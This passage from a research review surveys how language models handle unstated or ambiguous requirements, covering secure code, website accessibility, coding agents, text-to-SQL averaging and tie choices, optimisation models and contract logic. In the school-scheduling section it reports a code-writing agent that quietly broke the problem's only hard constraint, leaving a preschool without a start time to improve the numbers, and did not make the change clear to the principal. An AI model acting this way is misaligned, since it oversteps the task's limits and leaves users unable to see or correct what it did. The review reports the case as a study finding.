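None of the 42 resolvers that the 14 models wrote included this defence, even though the models had received a security specification that listed other checks. Yet 13 of the 14 named it when the researchers asked which checks a resolver needs. Adding the missing rule to the specification cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 34%.

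The models may have taken the specification as complete. By Levinson's Q-heuristic, a reader assumes that a careful author who wanted another check would have listed it, but authors also forget things. The experiment doesn't establish whether the models reasoned this way. It does show that a model's answer about what a secure program needs is a poor guide to what its own program does.

### Accessibility

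People also rarely think to ask for software that is accessible to people with disabilities. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites, each a course catalogue, meal planner or travel journal. The agents used models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Three automated tools then checked the sites' accessibility at several points while a script clicked through them.

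Eighty of the 90 sites passed every functional test, but none was fully accessible. All 90 had text with too little contrast with its background. On one site, a button's visible text was "EpochHistory, in context", but its label for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, was "Go to course catalog". Agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs where their reasoning was readable, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

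Full accessibility is hard to achieve because a single faint label is enough to fail, and human developers often fall short too. The *Business* page of AIMAC, a website that audits pages built by AI models, reports an average of 10.7 violations on model-built business pages and 44.8 errors on real business websites. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tools and real websites may be more complex. Models may well do better than many web developers and still leave out things that a blind user needs.

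Huq and colleagues also had the agents rebuild 24 of the sites using a file of general accessibility guidance. The average accessibility score rose from 88.06 to 92.13 out of 100, but the functional correctness score fell by 19 points. A second file, devoted to contrast, reduced the share of page elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4%. Neither file produced a fully accessible site.

### Which requirements models guess

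Models meet many requirements that nobody states. *What Prompts Don't Say*, by Yang and colleagues, found that models inferred 41.1% of unstated requirements when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. None of these tasks involves writing a program, but the prompts were the kind that developers write when they build a product on a language model.

The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each task, 60 in all. Some came from published prompts, some from failures that GPT-4o predicted, and some from mistakes in the output of smaller models. A requirement stayed on the list only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important.

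To compare stated and unstated requirements fairly, the researchers in effect arranged each task's 20 requirements in a circle and wrote prompts that each stated ten neighbouring ones. Every requirement was therefore stated in half of the prompts. Scripts and a language model checked whether the outputs met each requirement. The model's judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

A requirement counted as guessed only if at least 98% of a model's outputs met it when the prompt left it out. This threshold is strict, so the remaining 58.9% include some requirements that models usually met. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

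Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in some situations. A model can learn to start with a short summary as a general habit because that suits almost any explanation, but it has to recognise which trips call for a weather warning. Protections against attack are similarly conditional, which may partly explain why models leave them out.

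Developers don't seem to know which requirements they need to state. Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements that came from published prompts, so those prompts often state things the model would have done anyway.

Model updates also lowered accuracy more on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no test to catch the change.

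Models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt stated many of them, so stating everything was not a solution either. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Conflicts between requirements explain only part of this drop, since GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3% without any obvious conflict.

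Choosing which requirements to state worked better. A search program tried different subsets and kept those that led to the best results on the full list, including the requirements left out of the prompt. This raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. But similar patterns persist in 2026 models, where de Moura and colleagues found lost protections and Huq and colleagues measured a drop in functional correctness.

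More detail can even mislead a model about the main task. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) made programming problems vaguer or less complete and tested ten models on them. On 47 of the more than 1,000 problems in the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the change led at least two models to a correct solution and made none of the others fail. That is a small share, but it suggests that something in the original wording had hindered the models.

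### Wording with more than one reading

A prompt can also leave a choice open through its wording. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, built a benchmark called Orchid by rewriting each of 1,304 programming tasks in four ways, one for each type of ambiguity:

- Lexical ambiguity comes from a single word. A request for strings that contain a "pattern" may mean an exact piece of text or a regular expression.
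- Syntactic ambiguity comes from grammar. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the last word may refer to the sorted list or the original one.
- Semantic ambiguity comes from a phrase. Removing "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 may leave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or only 1, 3, 5.
- Vagueness, as Orchid uses the word, means a missing detail. "Return the product of the digits" replaced a task about odd digits only, so 3526 may give 180 or 15.

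Each model wrote five programs for each requirement, and two programs counted as conflicting if they differed in which tests they passed. On tasks adapted from the benchmark HumanEval+, ambiguity raised the share of conflicting pairs among GPT-4's own programs from 14.09% to 28.29%. On tasks adapted from another benchmark, BigCodeBench, the share of conflicting pairs across five models rose from 51.04% to 57.28%.

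In the comparison across models, more than half of the pairs of programs conflicted even when the requirement was clear, presumably often because one program was wrong. Ambiguity added only about six points, so these figures are weaker evidence about ambiguity than they might seem. Agreement between programs doesn't prove that a requirement is clear, either. Richter and Papadakis found that ten samples from a model all behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks in one benchmark.

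Ambiguity also lowered the share of programs that passed the tests by 7.22 percentage points on average. But a program passes only if it follows the original reading, even when another reading is more natural. For example, most people would multiply all the digits of 3526, but a program that does so fails. GPT-4 lost about 29 points on the BigCodeBench set whatever the type of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10, so something besides ambiguity may have been involved. The six models date from March 2023 to January 2025. Orchid is good evidence that ambiguous wording changes what programs do, but weak evidence of how often current models misread their users.

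### Larger projects

An agent working in an existing project has to find the code that settles what a request leaves unsaid. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong et al., 2026) tested this on 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects. It used the developers' discussions, code and tests to reconstruct the requirements each request had left implicit, which averaged 4.5 per task.

One bug report described how importing tab-separated files removed spaces at the ends of values even when the user had switched this off. It didn't mention that the fix must not change how comma-separated files are imported. An agent that changed the import code for both formats could fix the reported bug but break comma-separated imports.

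Zhou and colleagues ran the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On average the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best combination solved 49.7%. The agents were most reliable at recovering the purpose and scope of a change, and weaker on interfaces (how parts of a program communicate), code structure and the meaning of the data. Claude Code recovered 54.2% of the implicit points about structure, while Codex recovered 42.0% of those and 41.9% of the points about data.

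Missed requirements were the largest cause of failure for most combinations of agent and model, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. A language model assigned the causes, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of the 50 cases they checked. The list of implicit requirements is a bigger source of uncertainty. It came partly from the developers' final code, so some entries may be choices that another competent developer would have made differently.

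Real requests give agents even less detail. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) analysed 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a little context such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks were that sparse. When the researchers cut 381 benchmark tasks down to match the real requests, the success rate of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points (9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features).

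Kim and colleagues then tested which missing details mattered. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour improved results by about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the computer setup made no measurable difference. This is likely because an agent can often reproduce a crash itself, but the code may not show what should happen instead. For example, the request "this crashes on empty input, fix it" doesn't specify whether the program should return an empty result or report an error, a choice that falls in Wu's error-policy category.

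Explaining why the user wanted a new feature improved results by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear in only one of the four models in this part of the study. Only 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the reason for a feature. The tests left out the strongest models of the time and gave the agents a single message, whereas a real user can correct a wrong guess in a follow-up message.

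An agent that builds a project from scratch has no existing code to consult. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents vague product requests for 480 projects, along with a simulated user who could answer questions. The agents usually reproduced the behaviour visible in the request, but struggled with hidden constraints and unusual inputs. Asking questions helped, but the agents still did worse than ones given the full requirements from the start. Agents that uncovered more hidden requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests, because they also had to remember the answers and build them into the code.

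## How a number is calculated from a database

Text-to-SQL systems let people ask a database questions in everyday language. The user types a question such as "What was the total sales revenue?", and a language model turns it into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The database runs the query and returns a figure or a table. Many users can't read SQL, so they have to rely on the result alone.

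A query that returns a plausible number is more dangerous than one that fails with an error message, because the user can't tell from the number how it was calculated. Hu, Feng and colleagues point out in *ARCS* (2026) that total revenue depends on how the query treats refunded, cancelled and partly returned orders. A company could set its budget from the total without knowing which orders it includes.

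In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) describe a case from economics in which people, rather than a model, chose how to calculate an average. An influential study reported that countries with high public debt had average growth of −0.1% a year. The study averaged growth within each country first, so a single high-debt year in New Zealand counted as much as decades in another country. When later researchers corrected the data and counted every year equally, the average was 2.2%.

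### Two average prices

Xu and colleagues' main example is a request for "the average rental price per day" of the films in each age rating. Suppose a rating has two films that both cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Their daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2.00. But the average price is $6 and the average rental lasts four days, and dividing one by the other gives $1.50. In SQL the two interpretations differ only in where the division happens:

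```sql
AVG(rental_rate / rental_duration)         -- A: $2.00
AVG(rental_rate) / AVG(rental_duration)    -- B: $1.50
```

Interpretation A counts each film once. Interpretation B in effect counts each film once for every day of its rental: (2 × $3 + 6 × $1) / 8 = $1.50. If *r* is a film's daily price and *d* its rental period in days, then

B = A + Cov(*r*, *d*) / mean(*d*),

where the covariance, Cov, is negative when longer rentals cost less per day. Here it is −2, so B is 2/4 = $0.50 lower than A. The two agree only when the daily price has no overall tendency to rise or fall with the length of the rental.

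On a sample database of film rentals, the choice changes how ratings rank by average daily price. Under A, films rated G have the highest average of these three ratings at $0.668, followed by R at $0.662 and PG at $0.642. Under B, G has the lowest at $0.597, compared with $0.600 for PG and $0.616 for R.

Xu and colleagues gave the request to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four returned A, and Sonnet 5.5 also returned the alternative. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol didn't.

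### Testing one choice at a time

When a model leaves out B, it may be unable to write the query, or it may be able to and not offer it. A stronger model might fix the first problem, but the second may need only a change in procedure. Xu and colleagues designed a test that separates them:

1. They write two specific requests that differ in one phrase. One asks for "the average of each film's daily price", the other for the average price divided by the average duration.
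2. They write an open request that is otherwise the same but asks for the "average rental price per day".
3. The model answers each request under the same instructions. It must write a query, state any important assumption that the request doesn't settle, and add queries for other interpretations.
4. They run every query and compare its result with that of a reference query. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, judges whether the explanation names the choice.

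A wrong result on a specific request is a failure to compute. If the model answers both specific requests correctly but returns only one interpretation for the open request, that is a failure to report. If it raises the choice between interpretations on a specific request, that is a false alarm, because the wording already specifies which one to use.

The types of choice came from real mistakes. Xu and colleagues looked for benchmark questions that a model got wrong as worded but right from an exact description of the intended query. The wording had caused those errors, in some cases by leaving a choice open. The researchers then built new requests around such choices on 12 existing databases. Two of them reviewed the 307 sets that passed automatic checks, without seeing the models' answers, and kept 232. The results cover the 204 sets whose type of choice divides the authors of existing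 benchmarks:

| Choice | Sets | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | 61 | Average the films' daily prices, or divide two averages | $0.668 or $0.597 for films rated G |
| What to count | 47 | Count attendances at a club's events, or the different people who attended | 297 or 30 |
| Cut-off | 42 | With a cut-off of 2,802, include or exclude orders of exactly that amount | A different average |
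| Missing values | 29 | Compare a racing driver with those who have qualifying records, or with all drivers | 4.1 or 22.6 times the average |
| Ties | 24 | List exactly ten films with the most copies, or everything tied for tenth place too | 10 or 72 films |

(The remaining set concerns negation.)

Claude models wrote the requests, so their phrasing could have caused the gap. But when GPT-6 Sol rewrote 60 of the open requests, no model's results changed significantly. The requests are still tidier than real ones, and each tests a single choice, while a hurried analyst may leave several open at once.

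### What the models left out

The models answered the specific requests correctly in 80% to 98% of the sets. But among the sets where a model got both specific requests right, Sonnet 5.5 returned both interpretations of the open request only 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. The instructions had explicitly asked for other interpretations, so these low rates are not just the result of a prompt that called for one answer.

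Across all 204 sets, the models named the choice in 38% to 70% of their answers to the open request. Even when a model named the choice and could compute both interpretations, 10% to 65% of the time it still returned only one of the two numbers, leaving the user to ask for the other.

Most of the gap arose because models didn't report interpretations they could compute. In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it alone. Repeated sampling usually didn't recover the missing answers. Of 55 sets, five SQL-only answers from the same model included both interpretations for at most 14, while a single answer with an explanation from Sonnet 5.5 included both for 34.

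At most one in 204 responses from any model described a settled choice as open, though the models sometimes raised other choices that the test didn't cover. When a model stated which interpretation it had used, the statement matched its query at least 99% of the time. A user can therefore trust such a statement, but a model that states no interpretation may still have had to choose one.

Models did worst on ties, and none returned both interpretations for more than one of the tie sets. A request for the "top 10" films usually becomes a query ending in LIMIT 10, which cuts the list after ten rows. If 72 films qualify when ties are included, the database drops 62 of them more or less arbitrarily, and the user sees a normal-looking list of ten.

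The models' defaults were also hard to predict. In 61 of the sets about ties and counting, they mostly chose the simpler query, as benchmark authors usually do. On real benchmark questions on the same topics, they more often chose the more complex one.

### Benchmarks with one right answer

The best-known text-to-SQL benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, pair each question with one reference query and count an answer as correct if it returns the same result. As in Orchid, a model that reasonably interprets an ambiguous question differently from the reference query gets no credit, and a model that guesses the reference interpretation scores the same whether or not it reports that it made a choice.

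Xu and colleagues tested how often this matters by editing BIRD's reference queries to use the other interpretation wherever a question left a choice open. The answer changed on 156 of the 1,534 development questions, about one in ten. One of those questions asks for the tallest superhero, and BIRD's reference query returns only one of the two who are tied.

The researchers then checked 79 questions on which both interpretations seemed valid. The four models' answers matched BIRD's reference 25% of the time, but accepting either interpretation raised their accuracy to 57%. Of the 236 answers that didn't match, 99 were correct under the other interpretation. The increase would be much smaller on BIRD as a whole, since the researchers had picked questions where the choice of interpretation changes the answer.

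Some of the reference answers may simply be wrong. One question asks how many people with a certain diagnosis have a normal protein level. BIRD's answer is 780 because its query counts laboratory records, but there are only 37 such patients. It's hard to see 780 as a reasonable interpretation. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, classify several similar counting mistakes as errors. They found problems in 263 of 498 questions from a BIRD subset, and 78 of those involved an ambiguous question or an unclear output format. When they corrected a sample of 100 questions, some systems moved up or down the ranking by nine places. Benchmark designers can correct a wrong reference answer, but if a question has more than one reasonable interpretation, they need to accept more than one answer.

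There is also disagreement about whether ties are ambiguous. Hu and colleagues treat the handling of ties and rounding as conventions for a whole dataset, because otherwise nearly every question would count as ambiguous. In their benchmark, ARCS, they tell the model these conventions in advance. A company could settle these choices the same way by stating them in its settings.

That works where somebody has written the convention down. Where nobody has, a model can't assume one, because benchmark authors follow different conventions. The reference queries written for BIRD and Spider return a single row for over 90% of open questions about an extreme value. In two older collections that Spider imported, the reference queries do so for only 21 of 247 such questions. The poor results on ties therefore matter most for organisations that haven't set a rule.

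### When the wording has two meanings

The choice can also lie in the question's grammar or vocabulary. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, collected 1,277 ambiguous questions with all their meanings. They had a language model generate small databases in which each meaning gives a different result. The questions cover three types of ambiguity:

- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for every gym, or only for the activities that all the gyms have in common.
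- **Attachment.** In a request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the contract type may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- **Vagueness.** A question about who issued a certificate of deposit may refer to the bank, the branch or both.

Meta's Llama 3 70B strongly favoured certain meanings. When it answered a scope question correctly under at least one meaning, it treated the gyms separately more than 80% of the time. It applied the contract type to both groups in more than 97% of cases. When a question was vague, its answer usually covered one entity rather than both. It found every meaning of an ambiguous question less than 2% of the time.

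Strongly favoring one interpretation can be reasonable, since most people who ask what each gym offers probably want separate lists. But a model that nearly always makes the same choice will repeatedly fail users who meant something else, and its consistency may make the answer look more certain than it is.

Xu and colleagues found the same problem in the four models they tested, all newer than Llama 3. Even when a model could answer every clear version of an AMBROSIA question, it returned all the answers to the ambiguous version only 12% to 28% of the time. The models could compute the answers for 49% to 66% of the interpretations they missed, a lower share than for the calculation choices. With ambiguous wording, more of the misses therefore seem to happen because models can't compute the answer, though models also leave out answers they can compute.

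ARCS tests models on questions about six existing databases. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and people selected and revised them. One asks how many GitHub issues "are opened in 2025", which may or may not include old issues reopened that year. Models could ask a simulated user questions before answering, but GPT-6 Sol still got only 51% of the final results right. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 52% when it was given the intended interpretation and 26% when it had to find it.

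Training can help models find more of a question's possible interpretations. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), one model lists the interpretations it produces most readily, and a second model, trained for the task, adds any that are missing. On the AmbiQT test set, this raised the share of questions for which the models listed every interpretation from 26.0% to 53.2%. AmbiQT, from *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023), creates ambiguity by changing the database, for example by including both a "singer" and a "performer" column. On AMBROSIA, which the second model was not trained on, the share rose only from 16.9% to 18.8%.

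In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, raising its reward when it found more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question and lowering it when it gave extra answers to a clear one. The model found every interpretation of 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions, compared with 18.3% for a prompted model almost 60 times its size. Its lead was smaller on AmbiQT, which it hadn't trained on, at 49.1% to 38.2%.

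Another approach needs no special training. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) have one model propose the most likely interpretation and another look for an alternative. They run both queries and keep the alternative only if its result differs. On AMBROSIA, the trained model did better with access to the full database, but this method did better when the models could see only the names and structure of the tables, which is often all a company will share.

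### Answering each interpretation

Since models can usually compute the interpretation they leave out, Xu and colleagues tried changing the procedure. Their method, Decide-then-answer, first calls the model only to list the interpretations of the request. The model then answers up to four interpretations, each in a separate call. The system runs all the queries, discards any that fail and merges identical results. For the film request, the user sees the figures for A, a note that the request doesn't specify how to average the daily price, and the figures for B.

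The researchers compared Decide-then-answer with a system that returns one answer and states its interpretation, which is how commercial products appeared to work, based on their documentation. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, Decide-then-answer was 63 percentage points more likely to return every interpretation of an open request, and 29 points more likely to do so for AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. On clear requests, the share of returned queries that were correct (precision) did not fall.

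Part of the 63-point gain is automatic, because a system limited to one answer can never return two. A single prompt that asks for every interpretation is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, on 111 open requests, Decide-then-answer raised the number of complete answers from 64 to 78 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 47 to 62 for GPT-6 Sol, using about 2.5 calls per request instead of one. On AMBROSIA, both models still missed at least one interpretation of more than half of the ambiguous questions.

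The usual alternative is to ask the user. *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, when given a question about "Fresno schools", asks whether the user means the city or the county. Xu and colleagues compared Decide-then-answer with a system that asks whenever it finds an open choice. In a simulation on AMBROSIA questions, answering every interpretation took 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests and gave the right final answer to about nine more. Only 20 in every 100 questions were ambiguous, so some of the reduction in turns must have come from clear questions that the other system needn't have asked about.

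The simulated user always recognised the interpretation it had in mind. A real analyst might take the first number and ignore the rest, or might never have thought about the difference between A and B. The experiment is good evidence that showing several answers can save turns, but weak evidence that people will choose correctly among them. (Whether a question is worth its cost is a separate matter, as are other ways of displaying the choices.)

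Once the user has picked an interpretation, many systems have the model rewrite the conversation as a new, self-contained question. Xu and colleagues found it safer to keep the original request word for word and add one sentence, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration." This gave the right result for 80.7% of 363 interpretations, 10.5 percentage points more than rewriting. The rewritten questions usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column. On 85 real BIRD questions, adding a sentence led to correct answers 58.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for rewriting.

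## Constraints, formal rules and limits on action

Planning software looks for the best plan that meets a set of constraints. If a constraint is missing, it can return a plan that nobody can carry out, whereas a query with a missing condition returns a wrong figure. Someone who asks a colleague for a rota relies on the colleague to rule out many plans without being told. A model that translates the same request for planning software has to write those limits down, because the software applies only the constraints it is given.

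### From a description to a solver

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, give the standard form of such a problem:

minimize *f*(**x**) subject to *gᵢ*(**x**) ≤ 0 and *hⱼ*(**x**) = 0.

The decision variables **x** are the quantities to choose. The objective *f* is the number to make as small as possible, such as a cost, and *g* and *h* are the constraints. A program called a solver searches for the best values of **x**.

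Suppose a school wants the cheapest way to take 130 pupils on a trip. A bus seats 50 and costs £400, and a minibus seats 16 and costs £180. For *b* buses and *m* minibuses, the objective is 400*b* + 180*m*, and the only constraint in the request is 50*b* + 16*m* ≥ 130. A solver given only this constraint finds no cheapest plan, because nothing prevents *b* or *m* from being negative. Nine buses and minus 20 minibuses provide exactly 130 seats for £0, and adding more buses while subtracting more minibuses can lower the cost below zero without limit.

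| Constraints | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough seats | None | No lower limit |
| Also no negative numbers | 2.6 buses | £1,040 |
| Also whole vehicles | 2 buses and 2 minibuses | £1,160 |
| Whole vehicles, only one bus available | 1 bus and 5 minibuses | £1,300 |
| Whole vehicles, seats for ten adults too | 3 buses | £1,200 |

The ban on negative and fractional vehicles is settled, since no school could want anything else. The size of the bus company's fleet and the number of adults on the trip are missing, so the model has to assume something about both. If it assumes no adults, it recommends two buses and two minibuses, and a reader can't tell from the £1,160 total that only two seats are left for teachers.

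Some phrases call for a particular kind of constraint. If a company can ship goods from a warehouse only if it opens the warehouse, the usual translation is *x* ≤ *My*, where *x* is the amount shipped, *y* is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if not, and *M* is a number larger than any possible shipment. A language model that sets *M* to 1,000 when the best plan would ship 1,500 has added a capacity limit that wasn't in the instructions. *AlphaOPT* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2025) built a library of modelling lessons like this one, each with a condition for when it applies. The first version of a condition was often too narrow, so the system missed the lesson when it was needed, or so broad that the system retrieved it for the wrong problems.

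The survey's example, a five-hour plan for power stations, has a less obvious gap. The plan includes a cost for every unit that is switched on, but the description does not state which units are already running before the first hour. If a model assumes that no units are running, every unit used in the first hour incurs a start-up cost. If it assumes that all of them are, there are no start-up costs in that hour.

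The description also requires the selected plants to keep some output in reserve. The formula printed in the survey adds up the spare output of every plant, so a 100-megawatt plant that is switched off counts as 100 megawatts of reserve. A solver would run this formula without error, although it doesn't match the description.

### Dividing shifts fairly

The objective is often the vaguest part of a request, though it was obvious in the bus example. Suppose a manager asks a model to divide 12 shifts "fairly" among Ana, Ben and Chloe, who can work up to 8, 4 and 4 shifts respectively. The three numbers must be whole, add up to 12 and stay within each person's availability. Fifteen divisions meet these constraints.

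To choose among the fifteen, the model has to turn "fairly" into an objective. It could minimize the gap between the largest and smallest number of shifts, which gives 4, 4, 4 and a gap of 0. Or it could compare the share of their offered shifts that each person works, and minimize the gap between the largest and smallest share. The three people offered 16 shifts in total and 12 need filling, so each would work three quarters of what they offered. That gives 6, 3, 3, also with a gap of 0.

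A solver reports either division as optimal, which means only that no other feasible division scores better on the chosen objective. Under 4, 4, 4, Ben and Chloe work every shift they offered while Ana works half of hers. Under 6, 3, 3, Ana works twice as many shifts as either of the others. The manager might object to one or the other, but the solver's output can't settle which is fair. (A model could also combine the two measures, but then it would have to choose weights for them.)

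Both answers also assume that the shifts can be divided that way, because the request gives only totals and doesn't list which shifts each person can work. Suppose each shift needs one person, and Ben and Chloe are free only for the same four shifts, which Ana can't do. Ana must take the other eight, and Ben and Chloe share the remaining four. Neither 4, 4, 4 nor 6, 3, 3 is possible, but a solver that has only the totals will still return them.

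### Programs that run but solve the wrong problem

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake in solver programs written by language models. Some programs fail to run or have constraints that no plan can meet. Others run but solve the wrong problem, because the model misunderstood a constraint, chose an incorrect objective or made an invalid assumption. The second kind was more common on IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems.

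Over three rounds of reviewing its own work, the model corrected 66.7% of the programs that had failed to run but only 21.4% of those that ran and were wrong. Wrong programs that run are harder to fix because they produce no error message for the model to work from. The rates are rough, since they come from a single test on one benchmark, but the reason for the difference applies generally.

To catch the second kind, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to score how well a program fits the description, and used the scores to search for better programs. Accuracy on IndustryOR rose from 47.6% with plain prompting to 64.3%. But in both training and testing, a program counted as correct if its optimal value matched the benchmark's. In the shift example, both meanings of "fairly" have an optimal value of 0, so the test would accept either division, whichever one the benchmark's author meant.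 The researchers knew that a wrong program can reach the right value, and they also found an improvement when they compared the formulas themselves on 100 problems.

When the optimal values differ, the test accepts only the author's interpretation, as BIRD and Spider do. Training on the test may teach a model the author's defaults. Some reference answers are also wrong. Xiao and colleagues found errors in at least 26.4% of the 289 problems in NL4Opt, one of the most widely used benchmarks.

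Low scores on harder problems can have causes other than these mistakes. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best one succeeded on 39% of large problem instances. Success required finding a near-optimal plan at least as fast as a commercial solver, so a model could interpret a problem correctly and still fail.

### The school that lost its start time

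People can correct a wrong objective if they see the plan it leads to. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested this on a simplified version of a real problem from San Francisco. The task was to assign each of ten schools a start time of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 59,049 possible schedules.

Language models played the users, who were principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators. Each user had a hidden scoring formula that combined a preferred start time for one school, a limit on how many students start at once (which affects the number of buses), and a limit on the average change from current start times. The users expressed these as ordinary concerns, such as mornings being hard for families.

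An agent based on GPT-4.1 found a schedule with the highest possible score for 16.7% of the 436 users after a single message, and for 65.1% over a whole conversation. Telling the users to share everything in the first message raised the single-message figure only to 26.3%. Like the sweater shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study, many users raised a concern only after seeing an option that conflicted with it. For example, a user might ask for a later start and object to crowding only when a schedule produced it.

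The 65.1% is probably too high for real users. The simulated users could check each proposal against their formula and find out whether a better schedule existed, which real users can't do. The researchers also counted the best schedule from any point in the conversation. But neither advantage explains the low success rate after one message.

Conversation helps less when the user can't see the mistake. In one case, the simulated principal of Everett Middle School, working with an agent that wrote its own code, wanted a 9:30 start and students more spread out over the day. The agent offered to try leaving some schools without a start time, and the principal agreed. The agent then rewrote the program so that one preschool, McCoppin, no longer needed a start time and was left out of the average change if it had none.

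The problem's only hard constraint was that every school gets exactly one start time, and the agent broke it to improve the numbers. The agent mentioned the idea in general terms, but the principal couldn't read the code and had no way to tell that it had done this.

The agent that succeeded for 65.1% of users couldn't make this mistake, because it could change the program only through four predefined operations. It could fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of a goal, set a limit on a goal, or undo an earlier change. When the Everett principal asked it for a 9:30 start with less disruption, it reported that the average change couldn't go below 16 minutes and offered alternatives. The code-writing agent succeeded for 54.8% of users, while a general chatbot with no preparation for the problem succeeded for 31.4%. With GPT-5, the restricted agent's lead over the general chatbot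 shrank from 34 percentage points to 19.

Predefined operations prevent the model from making some choices silently, but they build in the designer's choices. These four operations treat reducing crowding and disruption as the goals for the whole district, so a principal worried about after-school sport has to express that concern as a start time.

### Translating rules into logic

Contracts and laws contain constraints too, and a model can translate them into first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some members of a group. A solver can then check whether a conclusion *H* follows from a premise *P*. *P* entails *H* if *P* and not-*H* can't both be true, and contradicts *H* if *P* and *H* can't both be true. Otherwise the answer is "neutral", meaning that *H* could be either true or false given *P*.

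This standard is stricter than ordinary reading. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that lets a recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Does it follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the contract? Let *U*(*p*) mean that the recipient uses the information for purpose *p*, *D*(*p*) that *p* was the purpose of the disclosure, and *S*(*p*) that the contract states *p*. The symbol ∀*p* means "for every purpose" and → means "if … then".

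- Premise: ∀*p* (*U*(*p*) → *D*(*p*))
- Conclusion: ∀*p* (*U*(*p*) → *S*(*p*))
- Missing link: ∀*p* (*D*(*p*) → *S*(*p*))

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third line, because the parties might have agreed on the purpose by e-mail, but many readers would assume the link. Wang and colleagues relabelled a set of such examples by the strict definition and marked as neutral 71 conclusions that the original annotators had accepted. Their own two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mostly about whether the text gave enough support for the conclusion.

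Wang and colleagues had five language models translate contract clauses into logical formulas. They then compared how accurately the Z3 solver and the same language model worked out the answer from those formulas. The language model was more accurate in every case. They attribute this to assumptions missing from the premises. When the formulas lack a link in the reasoning, the solver answers "neutral", while the language model supplies the link and often gets the expected answer.

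Part of the gap arose because much of the code the models wrote for the solver never ran, even after three repair attempts, and each failure counted against the solver.

| Model | Model's answer correct | Solver's answer correct | Unusable code | Solver, usable code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% | 64% |
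| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% | 59% |

(The last column divides the solver's score by the share of code that was usable.)

On this calculation, the advantage disappears for Llama and nearly disappears for gpt-oss. It remains for Qwen and Claude, but Claude's figures are inconsistent, since the separate types of error in the solver's answers add up to 12% while the overall error rate is 25.5%. Working from formulas also beat simply asking the model about the contract in only three of the five cases. The study is therefore modest evidence that unstated assumptions raise accuracy.

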